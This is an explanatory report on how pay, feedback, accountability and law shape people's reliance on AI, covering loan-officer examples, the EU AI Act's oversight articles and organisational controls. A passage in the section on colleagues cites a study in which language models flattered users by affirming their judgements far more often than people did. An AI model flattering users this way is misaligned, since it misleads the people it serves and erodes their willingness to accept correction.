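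How people and AI divide the work can also affect people's later skills. Heydari cites a field experiment in which students did better while they could use a standard GPT-4 chatbot, but worse than a control group once they lost access. A version with guidance from teachers largely avoided this harm, even though it used the same model.

Heydari warns that an organisation might mistake such a decline for progress. Suppose staff score 80 without AI and 90 with it, then 70 and 85 a few years later. The benefit of AI appears to have grown from 10 points to 15, although the decisions have become worse. To detect this, the organisation would have to track the joint score as well as the gap. As in the Polish colonoscopy study, it could not tell whether the arrangement had caused the decline without a comparison group that had worked differently over the same period.

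## How feedback, pay and reputation shape reliance on AI

An organisation can change how much its staff rely on an AI system without replacing the staff or the system, or dividing the work differently. Loan officers may check a model's recommendations more carefully if the bank pays them to, and may learn when to trust the model if they find out which borrowers repaid. They may also follow the model less often if a manager can see how often they do.

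### When accepting the AI's answer pays best

Ordinary pay can encourage over-reliance even among people who know exactly how accurate they and the AI are, as Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue. In their model, a reviewer either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone, which takes effort. The reviewer earns a reward for a right decision and pays a penalty for a wrong one. Accepting is the reviewer's best choice when

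*a* ≥ *h* − effort / (reward + penalty),

where *a* is the chance that the AI is right and *h* is the chance that the reviewer would be right after solving the case.

Suppose a loan officer gains $1 for a right decision and loses $1 for a wrong one, and a careful check takes effort that the officer values at 30 cents. On one kind of application, the model is right 80% of the time and an officer who checks is right 90% of the time. Accepting the model's answer earns the officer an average of 60 cents (80 − 20). Checking earns 50 cents (90 − 10 − 30), so the officer is better off accepting. But if each wrong decision costs the bank $1,000, each check would save the bank $100 on average.

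The bank could double the reward and the penalty, which would make checking worth $1.30 and accepting $1.20. It could instead pay a bonus for each case the officer solves correctly alone. Holstein and colleagues calculate that a bonus equal to the effort divided by *h*, here about 33 cents, would lead the officer to check whenever they are more accurate than the model. An employer should not always want this, however. If a wrong decision cost the bank only $2, a check would save 20 cents but take 30 cents' worth of effort.

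### A bonus for independent work

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. The study randomly assigned each participant to one of three pay schemes with the same maximum payout. The first paid 6 pence for every right answer. The second paid 3 pence, plus 3 pence if the participant had classified the photograph themselves. The third paid 3 pence, plus 6 pence if the participant had classified the photograph themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

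| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right answers where the AI tends to beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

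The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer, but the evidence that they improved decisions is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly statistically significant. But with 60 people in each group, their reported effect size implies a margin of error of about four points either way. Even the seven-point gain on photographs where people tend to beat the AI has an implied margin of about eleven points. Their method of weighting participants may have made the results look more precise than they are.

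Some participants also gamed the bonus by choosing to work alone and then submitting the AI's answer. Holstein and colleagues put the rate of such answers at 17% without a bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 45% with the bonus on every photograph. These figures must include some honest agreement, because people who classify nearly every photograph themselves will often agree with the AI. But several participants wrote that they had gamed the bonus for the money. Gaming may explain why accuracy rose on the photographs where the AI tends to do better, even though people accepted its answers less often there.

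Participants offered the targeted bonus found the work more demanding and finished fewer photographs, so they gave roughly 15.4 right answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. An employer that needs a high volume of decisions might prefer to offer no bonus.

Paying people for accuracy alone can make them rely on AI more. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) had almost 1,500 participants estimate prices with or without an algorithm's help. Those whose pay depended on their own performance, or on beating others, spent longer on the task and gave the advice more weight than those on fixed pay, but their errors did not fall significantly. Participants made their own estimate before they saw the advice, so accepting it saved them little work, whereas in the model by Holstein and colleagues, people are tempted to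 accept advice because it saves work. Greiner and colleagues contrast their result with experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives led people to put in unproductive effort instead of using an algorithm.

### Paying for checks when errors are rare

Paying for accuracy becomes an expensive way to keep people attentive as the AI improves. Suppose a check always catches the model's mistakes, and a bank pays its officers for right decisions but doesn't fine them for wrong ones. An officer who skips the check loses that pay only when the model is wrong. If the effort of checking is worth 30 cents to the officer, the bank must pay at least 30 cents divided by the model's error rate to make checking worthwhile. That is $3 per right decision if the model fails once in 10 cases, $30 if it fails once in 100 and $300 if it fails once in 1,000.

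Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the necessary pay grows without limit under any scheme that rewards only the accuracy of the final decisions. Random spot checks and bonuses for a high overall score do not solve the problem, although pay may grow more slowly under some schemes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm in this position may rationally delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

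Yin and colleagues propose solving this problem by planting errors. The employer makes the AI's output wrong on a small random share of cases whose answers it already knows, and pays a bonus each time a worker corrects one. If the bank plants errors in 5% of cases, a $6 bonus is enough to cover a 30-cent check, because the officer earns an average of 30 cents per check. The bonus can stay the same however rarely the model fails on its own. Ordinary test cases would not give the officer the same reason to check, because a good model would get nearly all of them right and the officer could pass by accepting its answers.

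Mitchell and colleagues suggested planted errors as a test of attention, and Yin and colleagues use them as a basis for pay. The scheme depends on workers not knowing which errors are planted. The AI's past mistakes would look natural, but an employer may not have enough of them. If an officer missed a planted error, a bank would also have to stop it before it affected a customer. The proof assumes that people weigh effort against money, so it cannot show how professionals who already check the AI's work because they feel a duty to would respond. Some might resent being tested this way.

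AI can also make employees' effort more expensive in work they do themselves. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) presents a theoretical model which assumes that AI makes satisfactory work much easier but excellent work only somewhat easier. Under that assumption, employers have to pay more to sustain high effort, and some replace demanding, well-paid jobs with undemanding, badly paid ones. If a bank did this with the jobs of the officers who review its AI model, it would save on wages but could lose their careful checks.

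### Explanations with and without feedback

Someone who wants to check the AI's work still has to learn which answers are worth checking. Outcome feedback should help, but only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis included it. Berger and colleagues compared synergy in experiments with and without feedback, using Hedges' g as before. The table gives their estimates with 95% credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

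| Experimental conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable. For example, a loan officer might see that a model relied heavily on an applicant's short credit history. The officer would need to learn how many such applicants repaid to tell whether this makes the model's answer less trustworthy. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference to synergy.

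The estimate for explanations with feedback is imprecise. Its interval includes zero, and it is based on 24 effect sizes from at most ten papers. The difference between explanations with and without feedback is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. No experiment in the meta-analysis randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the experiments that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as by using tasks that are easier to learn. The direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the experiments one at a time, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

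In three studies where individual decisions could be followed over time, participants learned to side with a better AI when they had informative signals to learn from, but not when such signals were missing. Feedback therefore seems to need these signals to teach people when to rely on AI. An officer who learns that the model was wrong on one application in ten, but sees nothing that sets those applications apart, can learn how far to trust the model overall but not when to overrule it.

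Explanations can also appear more useful than they are. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants relied appropriately on AI in 61.8% of decisions when they saw only its overall advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw more detailed advice and explanations. The added information made them follow the AI more often, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all versions, they rejected right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so following the AI more often was enough to raise the rate of appropriate reliance.

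### Learning from AI and learning about AI

People who work with an AI repeatedly can learn both from it and about it. An estate agent might learn from a house-price model how much a second bathroom adds to a price, which would improve the agent's own estimates. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) calls this learning from AI. Learning about AI means finding out how much weight its advice deserves.

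Jiang and colleagues had 288 participants predict house prices with different kinds of AI model. Transparent models, especially those with only a few rules, helped participants learn from AI and later make better predictions on their own. Black-box models, which hide their reasoning, and more complex transparent models helped participants learn about AI, in that they became less likely to discount good advice. Perhaps people who can see a simple rule also notice what it leaves out, and then trust it less than its record justifies.

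The best model therefore depended on the user. Participants who were weak at the task did best with a transparent model of moderate complexity. Stronger participants did best with a black box, since they had less to learn about house prices and were more inclined to dismiss the advice. An organisation thus has to choose between better joint decisions now and better unaided judgement later. A bank that gave its best officers a black box might get more accurate decisions from them, but they would learn less that would help them during an outage. The experiment took place in a laboratory, so it cannot show whether either kind of learning would last for months at work.

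People can also learn the wrong lessons about AI. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) tests the hypothesis that people judge an AI by the features that make a task easy or hard for humans. If they do, a single mistake on an easy application could make officers distrust a model on difficult ones, where it might be very good. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information, and less because they underestimated the AI. Feedback on the AI's record alone would not correct that overestimate, so people may also need feedback on their own accuracy.

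### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

Concern for their reputation can discourage people from using advice they would otherwise accept. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, workers gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could switch to it. A human resources specialist would score each worker, and the score affected their chance of a second job at double the pay. Almog randomly assigned whether the specialist saw only a worker's accuracy or also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

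| | Evaluator sees accuracy only | Evaluator also sees AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Right answers after seeing the AI's advice | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers switched to the AI's answer less often when the specialist could see their AI use, even though this was likely to hurt their accuracy and with it their chance of more work. Their own first answers were right only about 55% of the time, and they knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. They also knew that the specialist had been told to consider only how accurately they would do the same AI-assisted task again.

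Workers whose AI use was visible did not become better at choosing which advice to reject. Almog took the decisions of workers whose AI use was private and reversed 14% of their switches at random. This reduced their gain from the AI's help from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose use was visible. The workers whose use was visible also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate.

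Almog tried to reassure one group by telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform, but they avoided the AI just as much. The workers' fears had some basis. When 93 of them later rated other people's results, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking accurate partners.

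Almog concludes that workers feared they would seem to lack confidence in their own judgement. When workers chose a compliment for their public profile, 25.8% of those whose AI use would be disclosed chose one about confidence, compared with 11.9% of the others. However, the first group was told that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers and that the compliment could help, which may have prompted some of these choices.

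The experiment involved a short job and an AI that was far better than the workers. With a worse AI, the same reluctance could protect people from over-reliance. In a firm that admires AI use, visibility might have the opposite effect. Still, the result is a problem for any organisation that records who followed the AI so that it can explain its decisions later. It could keep those records for audits and leave the overall rate of AI use out of performance reviews.

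### Being judged on the decision or on its result

Outcome accountability means answering for how a decision turned out, and process accountability means answering for how it was made. The two can conflict. Suppose a loan officer with no special information overrules a model that is right 95% of the time, and the officer turns out to be right about the borrower. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways of grading such behaviour. The officer's reliance on the model was appropriate if graded by outcome, but not if graded by strategy, because the officer should have followed whichever of the two was expected to do better, which was the model.

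Research on accountability and automation began with simulated flight. In one experiment described by Skitka in *Automation*, 80 students tracked a target while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these six, compared with 0.2 among those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always right. Over all 100 events, they still gave more correct responses than the students without it, about 89 compared with 84.

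Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people made fewer errors of this kind when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability in an experiment made no significant difference to professional pilots' performance. It may have added little because pilots are already responsible for people's lives every day. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and such pilots may be more careful in general.

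The best comparison of process and outcome accountability comes from a forecasting tournament that did not involve AI. For *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to answer for their process, their results, both or neither over ten months. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others, and accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for process. Earlier researchers had warned that focusing on results worsens judgement. The tournament's length may explain the difference, because luck matters less over many forecasts and people have time to learn from their mistakes.

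Almog's experiment is the closest test with a modern AI system. All workers were accountable for their accuracy, and some were also accountable for how often they switched to the AI's answer. The added accountability made decisions worse. But the switching rate is a crude measure of process, because it doesn't distinguish sensible acceptance from careless acceptance. Evaluating whether workers had checked the evidence might have encouraged better decisions. A more direct test, registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), is examining how accountability for an AI's errors affects people's reliance on a forecasting tool. It is due to run until December 2027.

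Holding people accountable for outcomes also has a drawback when the organisation measures only part of the outcome. For example, some participants avoided an AI's explanations when their bonuses depended on loan repayment.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Both outcome feedback and outcome accountability require someone to learn the outcome. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan.

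| | Officer lends | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends lending | The bank learns whether both were right | The bank never learns whether overruling the model was right |
| Model recommends refusal | The bank learns whether overruling the model was right | The bank never learns whether both were wrong |

An officer can therefore learn from overruling the model only when it recommended refusal. Officers who wrongly turn away applicants the model favours will never see their mistakes, and may grow more confident with every loan that goes well. If the bank judges officers only on defaults, it rewards this caution. Rewarding approvals as well, as the Chinese lender began to do in July 2024, discourages excessive caution but cannot reveal which refusals were mistakes.

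Even when outcomes do appear, they may come too late to be useful. Holstein and colleagues note that their bonuses would be harder to use where results are slow to appear or where staff earn fixed salaries. If a two-year loan fails near the end of its term, the loan officer learns about a model that the bank may already have replaced. Radiologists face a similar delay before they learn which cancers screening missed.

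Feedback can also be too noisy for an individual to learn from. If 5% of loans default when an officer follows the model and 8% default when the officer overrules it, the bank would need about 1,000 loans of each kind to detect the difference reliably. The bank could pool many officers' records and report the result to all of them.

Organisations can create some of the missing feedback. A bank can plant errors and tell officers at once whether they caught them, though this only teaches them about the kinds of mistake the bank thought to plant. Experts can review refused applications, but they may share the officers' blind spots. The most direct method is to lend to a few refused applicants chosen at random. In the earlier invented example, the model refused 500 people, half of whom would have repaid. Lending to 20 of them would probably produce about ten defaults and ten repaid loans, and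 the bank could use these results to estimate how many good borrowers it was turning away.

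## What rules requiring human oversight achieve

A bank can choose how to pay its loan officers and what feedback to give them, but the law may require it to involve a person in lending decisions. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) finds three reasons for such rules in the literature. People may catch an AI's errors and biases, they can answer for the outcome, and they can respond with empathy to individual circumstances. A rule may serve only one of these purposes. For example, an officer who accepts every recommendation gives a rejected applicant someone to complain to, but catches no errors.

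### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness or screens job applicants, and AI in many medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

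The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the AI system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the system is used to help make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

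These articles mainly cover the tool and the overseer's abilities, with little on how to arrange the work, and Article 26 explicitly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Suppose two banks give their officers the same training and the same right to overrule a model. One has them assess each applicant for half an hour before they see the recommendation. The other shows the recommendation at once, allows two minutes per applicant and pays by volume. A regulator might decide that the second bank fails to provide the "necessary support", but the article does not define that phrase. Corrêa and colleagues count the lack of provisions on organisational oversight among the Act's weaknesses.

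Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still scored lower when the AI's recommendations contained errors.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. However, the Act does not require them to compare the faces before learning that the AI has found a match, so both could start from the same wrong answer. The two-person rule also does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

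### Which duties apply now

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and Council of the EU made the delay law in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on fully automated decisions (Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law) | May 25, 2018 |
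| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4 of the AI Act) | February 2, 2025, with weaker wording since July 27, 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, did not appear until October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments are largely cosmetic and only gain time.

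Lawmakers also weakened a duty already in force, which required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations now have to "take measures to support" AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. A bank could comply by offering suitable training even if some of its officers still could not recognise a wrong recommendation.

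Many older systems will be exempt from the oversight duties for longer. If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The Chinese lender's model began to reject too many applicants after regulators capped interest rates. A European model that deteriorated for a similar reason could remain exempt, because the exemption depends on design rather than performance.

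### When a human decision is automated in practice

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

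The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole, because a lender could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from Schufa, a credit agency. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa's automated score would be treated as preparation and fall outside Article 22. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases and that any other reading would leave a gap in legal protection.

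Under the ruling, the score's influence on the result matters, not who formally decides. The ruling gives no percentage, and how often staff follow a score is an ambiguous measure, because officers who understand that a model is usually right will nearly always follow it, and so will officers who never read the file. A lender that wanted its decisions to look less automated could press staff to overrule the model more often. If staff chose those cases badly, the lender would reduce its legal risk but make worse decisions.

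Some countries outside Europe have less detailed rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions based solely on automated profiles, explicitly including profiles of creditworthiness. A lender that refuses a contract on this basis must generally let the applicant respond, and must explain the system's logic well enough for them to do so. The provision does not require anyone to supervise the system while it runs.

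The South African approach does more for accountability than for reliability. An applicant can point out that the lender has recorded the wrong income, but cannot know that the model underrates everyone from one region. The EU will have both kinds of rule once Articles 14 and 26 apply, although the GDPR may change. In October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on amendments to data protection law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with other EU institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

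### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination by an AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs.

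The researchers randomly varied the help participants received. One group worked alone, another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants with an AI knew which kind it was, and the researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

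Participants followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women and Germans. Those who used the fair AI showed no preference for women, while those who used the generic AI preferred men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, and the generic AI also led people to choose against Italians.

But participants did not follow either AI very much. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their pay depended on how their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned more by always following the recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

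The researchers conclude, correctly, that oversight does not prevent discrimination by a biased AI, but it may still have reduced that discrimination. The generic AI strongly favoured men, and people who often ignored it probably favoured men less than the AI would have alone. The experiment cannot confirm this because it had no condition in which the AI decided by itself. Any such reduction also had a drawback, because people were just as reluctant to follow the fair AI.

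Gaudeul and colleagues also write that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Participants' stated preferences did influence their choices, but by about the same amount in all three groups, so the AI neither strengthened nor weakened that influence.

The choices were much simpler than real hiring and lending decisions. Participants saw only each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The jobs consisted of adding numbers for five minutes, and the loans were small sums in a game in which the borrower decided how much to return. A recruiter who meets candidates, works with colleagues and fears a discrimination claim might behave differently.

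Interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment suggest why formal authority may not be enough. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right.

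EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with training, continuous monitoring and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These are sensible responses to the interviews, but the experiment varied only the AI, so it provides no evidence that any of these measures would reduce discrimination.

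### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies, argues that a rule requiring human oversight could be worse than useless if overseers often fail. Green cites research showing that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer objections to an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and neither the agency nor the company that sold the algorithm has to fix it.

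Plenty of evidence shows that human oversight is unreliable. For example, the radiologists improved little with AI, and the physicians did not notice when it failed. The evidence that oversight leads organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise reject is weaker. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the researcher Johannes Walter says that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement. But Article 22 does create the kind of incentive Green describes, because organisations can take a decision outside its scope by adding a person. The Schufa ruling limits this incentive but does not remove it.

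Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A bank might test its oversight by giving officers past applications with known outcomes, some of them with wrong recommendations from the model. If officers with the model did no better than the model alone, the bank could not cite their presence as a safeguard against the model's errors.

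A test before adoption measures people when they are alert and the system is new. Officers who catch planted errors in a two-day trial may stop checking after a year in which the model is almost always right. An organisation would therefore have to repeat the test, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for the overseers of AI agents. Requiring proof in advance could also delay useful systems. Comparing a new arrangement only with perfection would ignore the errors people make without AI.

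A common reply to Green is that imperfect review still catches some errors, but it can also add new ones. The radiologists in the knee MRI study caught most of the AI's errors but rejected its correct answers so often that they did worse than the AI alone. Review is easier to defend where the errors it catches are much more serious than those it adds. For example, wrongly denying someone asylum can do far more harm than asking an official to look at a file again.

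The reply is stronger for the right to contest a decision. Someone who reviews a complaint sees a case that the affected person believes is wrong and hears their reasons, whereas someone who reviews every case sees mostly correct decisions and often has the same information as the AI. For example, an applicant might explain that they are the plaintiff in a lawsuit, not the defendant, which the model could not tell from its data. Complaints are an incomplete safeguard, because people who do not know that an AI was involved, or who lack time and confidence, may never complain.

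Green's proposal is compatible with this kind of review. A bank could test its model thoroughly, use it for routine decisions and have its officers review only uncertain cases and appeals. Whether Articles 14 and 26 would allow this depends on what regulators accept as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that conventional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but needs something closer to an experiment to find out whether staff would press it in time.

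### Colleagues, developers and the people affected

Green wants institutions to take over much of the burden that the law places on individual overseers. Banks keeps the overseer and links the quality of oversight to working relationships. On her view, a doctor's expertise develops through consultations, disagreements and corrections, so an organisation can weaken oversight by disrupting these exchanges.

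AI could make colleagues seem unnecessary. A precise risk score or a fluent answer seems certain, so a professional may not ask for a second opinion. Banks adds that chatbots tend to flatter. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did so. Professionals who get used to such agreement may become less willing to accept criticism from colleagues.

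The flattery study does not measure oversight, so the last step of this argument is a hypothesis. It is also less relevant to a model that produces only a score. Other evidence does support asking a colleague. In the analysis by Berger and colleagues, sending cases where a person and the AI disagreed to a second person worked better than giving one person AI advice. That second person had not seen the AI's answer, though. Colleagues who discuss a case before judging it may come to share a mistake. An organisation could get the benefits of both independent judgement and discussion by asking people to record their own judgements first and then discuss the cases on which they differ.

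Relationships with developers matter for errors that users cannot fix alone. Banks describes professionals who help to collect and correct data, monitor models with technical staff and adapt them to their profession's standards. A loan officer who notices that a model misreads seasonal income can overrule it for one farmer, but the bank can correct it for every farmer if the officer can reach the team that maintains the model. Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers of risks and serious incidents, but an officer might not consider a run of slightly odd recommendations to be either.

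### Controls inside the organisation

Organisations can also set up their own controls, whatever the law requires, though some will document them mainly to satisfy an inspector. According to IAPP, companies preparing for Article 26 often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. IAPP recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated and what happens when the AI behaves abnormally. Most of these records would still show only that a control exists. The table separates them from evidence that the control works.

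| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on local data | A report on the system's accuracy for the organisation's own cases | Fewer errors after the organisation acts on the report |
| Monitoring of overrides | A record of who overruled the AI and when | Overrides are right more often than wrong, or become so |
| Authority to stop the system | A named person and a procedure | That person stops a failing system early enough in a drill or a real incident |
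| Independent audit | A published audit | The audit finds known faults, and the organisation corrects them |

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% said they had tested for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to run local tests, so patients at poorer hospitals may have less protection. The survey does not show how good the tests were or whether anyone acted on the results.

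Local testing can expose a serious weakness in an AI tool. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays at one Michigan hospital system, the software missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. A nurse would have noticed the false alarms but could easily have overlooked the missed cases, because the software gave no sign of them. The study did not measure whether patients did better once the weakness was known.

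Monitoring can also detect a decline that no individual officer would notice. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%. An officer who learns the outcome of 20 decisions should expect two errors before the change and three after it, a difference far too small to notice. Across 400 decisions, the bank should expect 40 errors before and 60 after, and chance alone would very rarely produce such an increase. An ordinary reviewer can spot this if the bank records outcomes and makes it that person's job to check them.

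A bank can't tell from its override rate alone whether human review makes decisions more accurate. Suppose officers at its northern and southern branches each overrule the model on 100 of 1,000 applications, a rate of 10%. The northern officers are right in 70 of those cases, which makes their branch's decisions four percentage points more accurate than the model's. The southern officers are right in 30, which makes their branch's decisions four points less accurate. To find out which branch's overrides help, the bank has to know how the disputed cases turned out, and it will lack that information for many of the applicants it refused.

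The authority to stop a system is useful only if people use it at the right time. When teams in the trivia tournament muted a weak AI, they usually did so too late. Stopping a bank's model would be harder, since it would disrupt the business and the person responsible might have to defend the decision to a manager. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre put their employer's interests first, and many people in that position would probably wait. A bank could reduce the pressure by agreeing beforehand to stop the model at a set error rate, such as 60 errors in 400 decisions. Some of these stops would be false alarms, so the bank would also need enough staff to handle applications without the model.

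The closest experimental evidence on this kind of control comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested checkpoints in AI-assisted research. Fewer runs failed with checkpoints, but the difference could be due to chance, and a research project is much easier to halt than a lending business.

Independent audits do not rely on people who have an interest in keeping the system running. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare the tools' results by sex, race and ethnicity, and to publish a summary. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

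The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion and leaves employers to judge whether theirs do. An employer can therefore conclude that its recruiters have enough influence to make an audit unnecessary, much as a European lender might once have avoided Article 22 by having an employee sign off on a score. The law also does not require an employer that publishes a poor result to change the tool, although the employer may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

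A regulator that can demand records can investigate an organisation even if the organisation sees no need for an audit. In the Apple Card investigation, New York's financial regulator examined applicants' data that no complaining customer could have obtained. But it began only after a public complaint, when the bank had already made its credit decisions.

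## How responsibility is divided among people, organisations and AI systems

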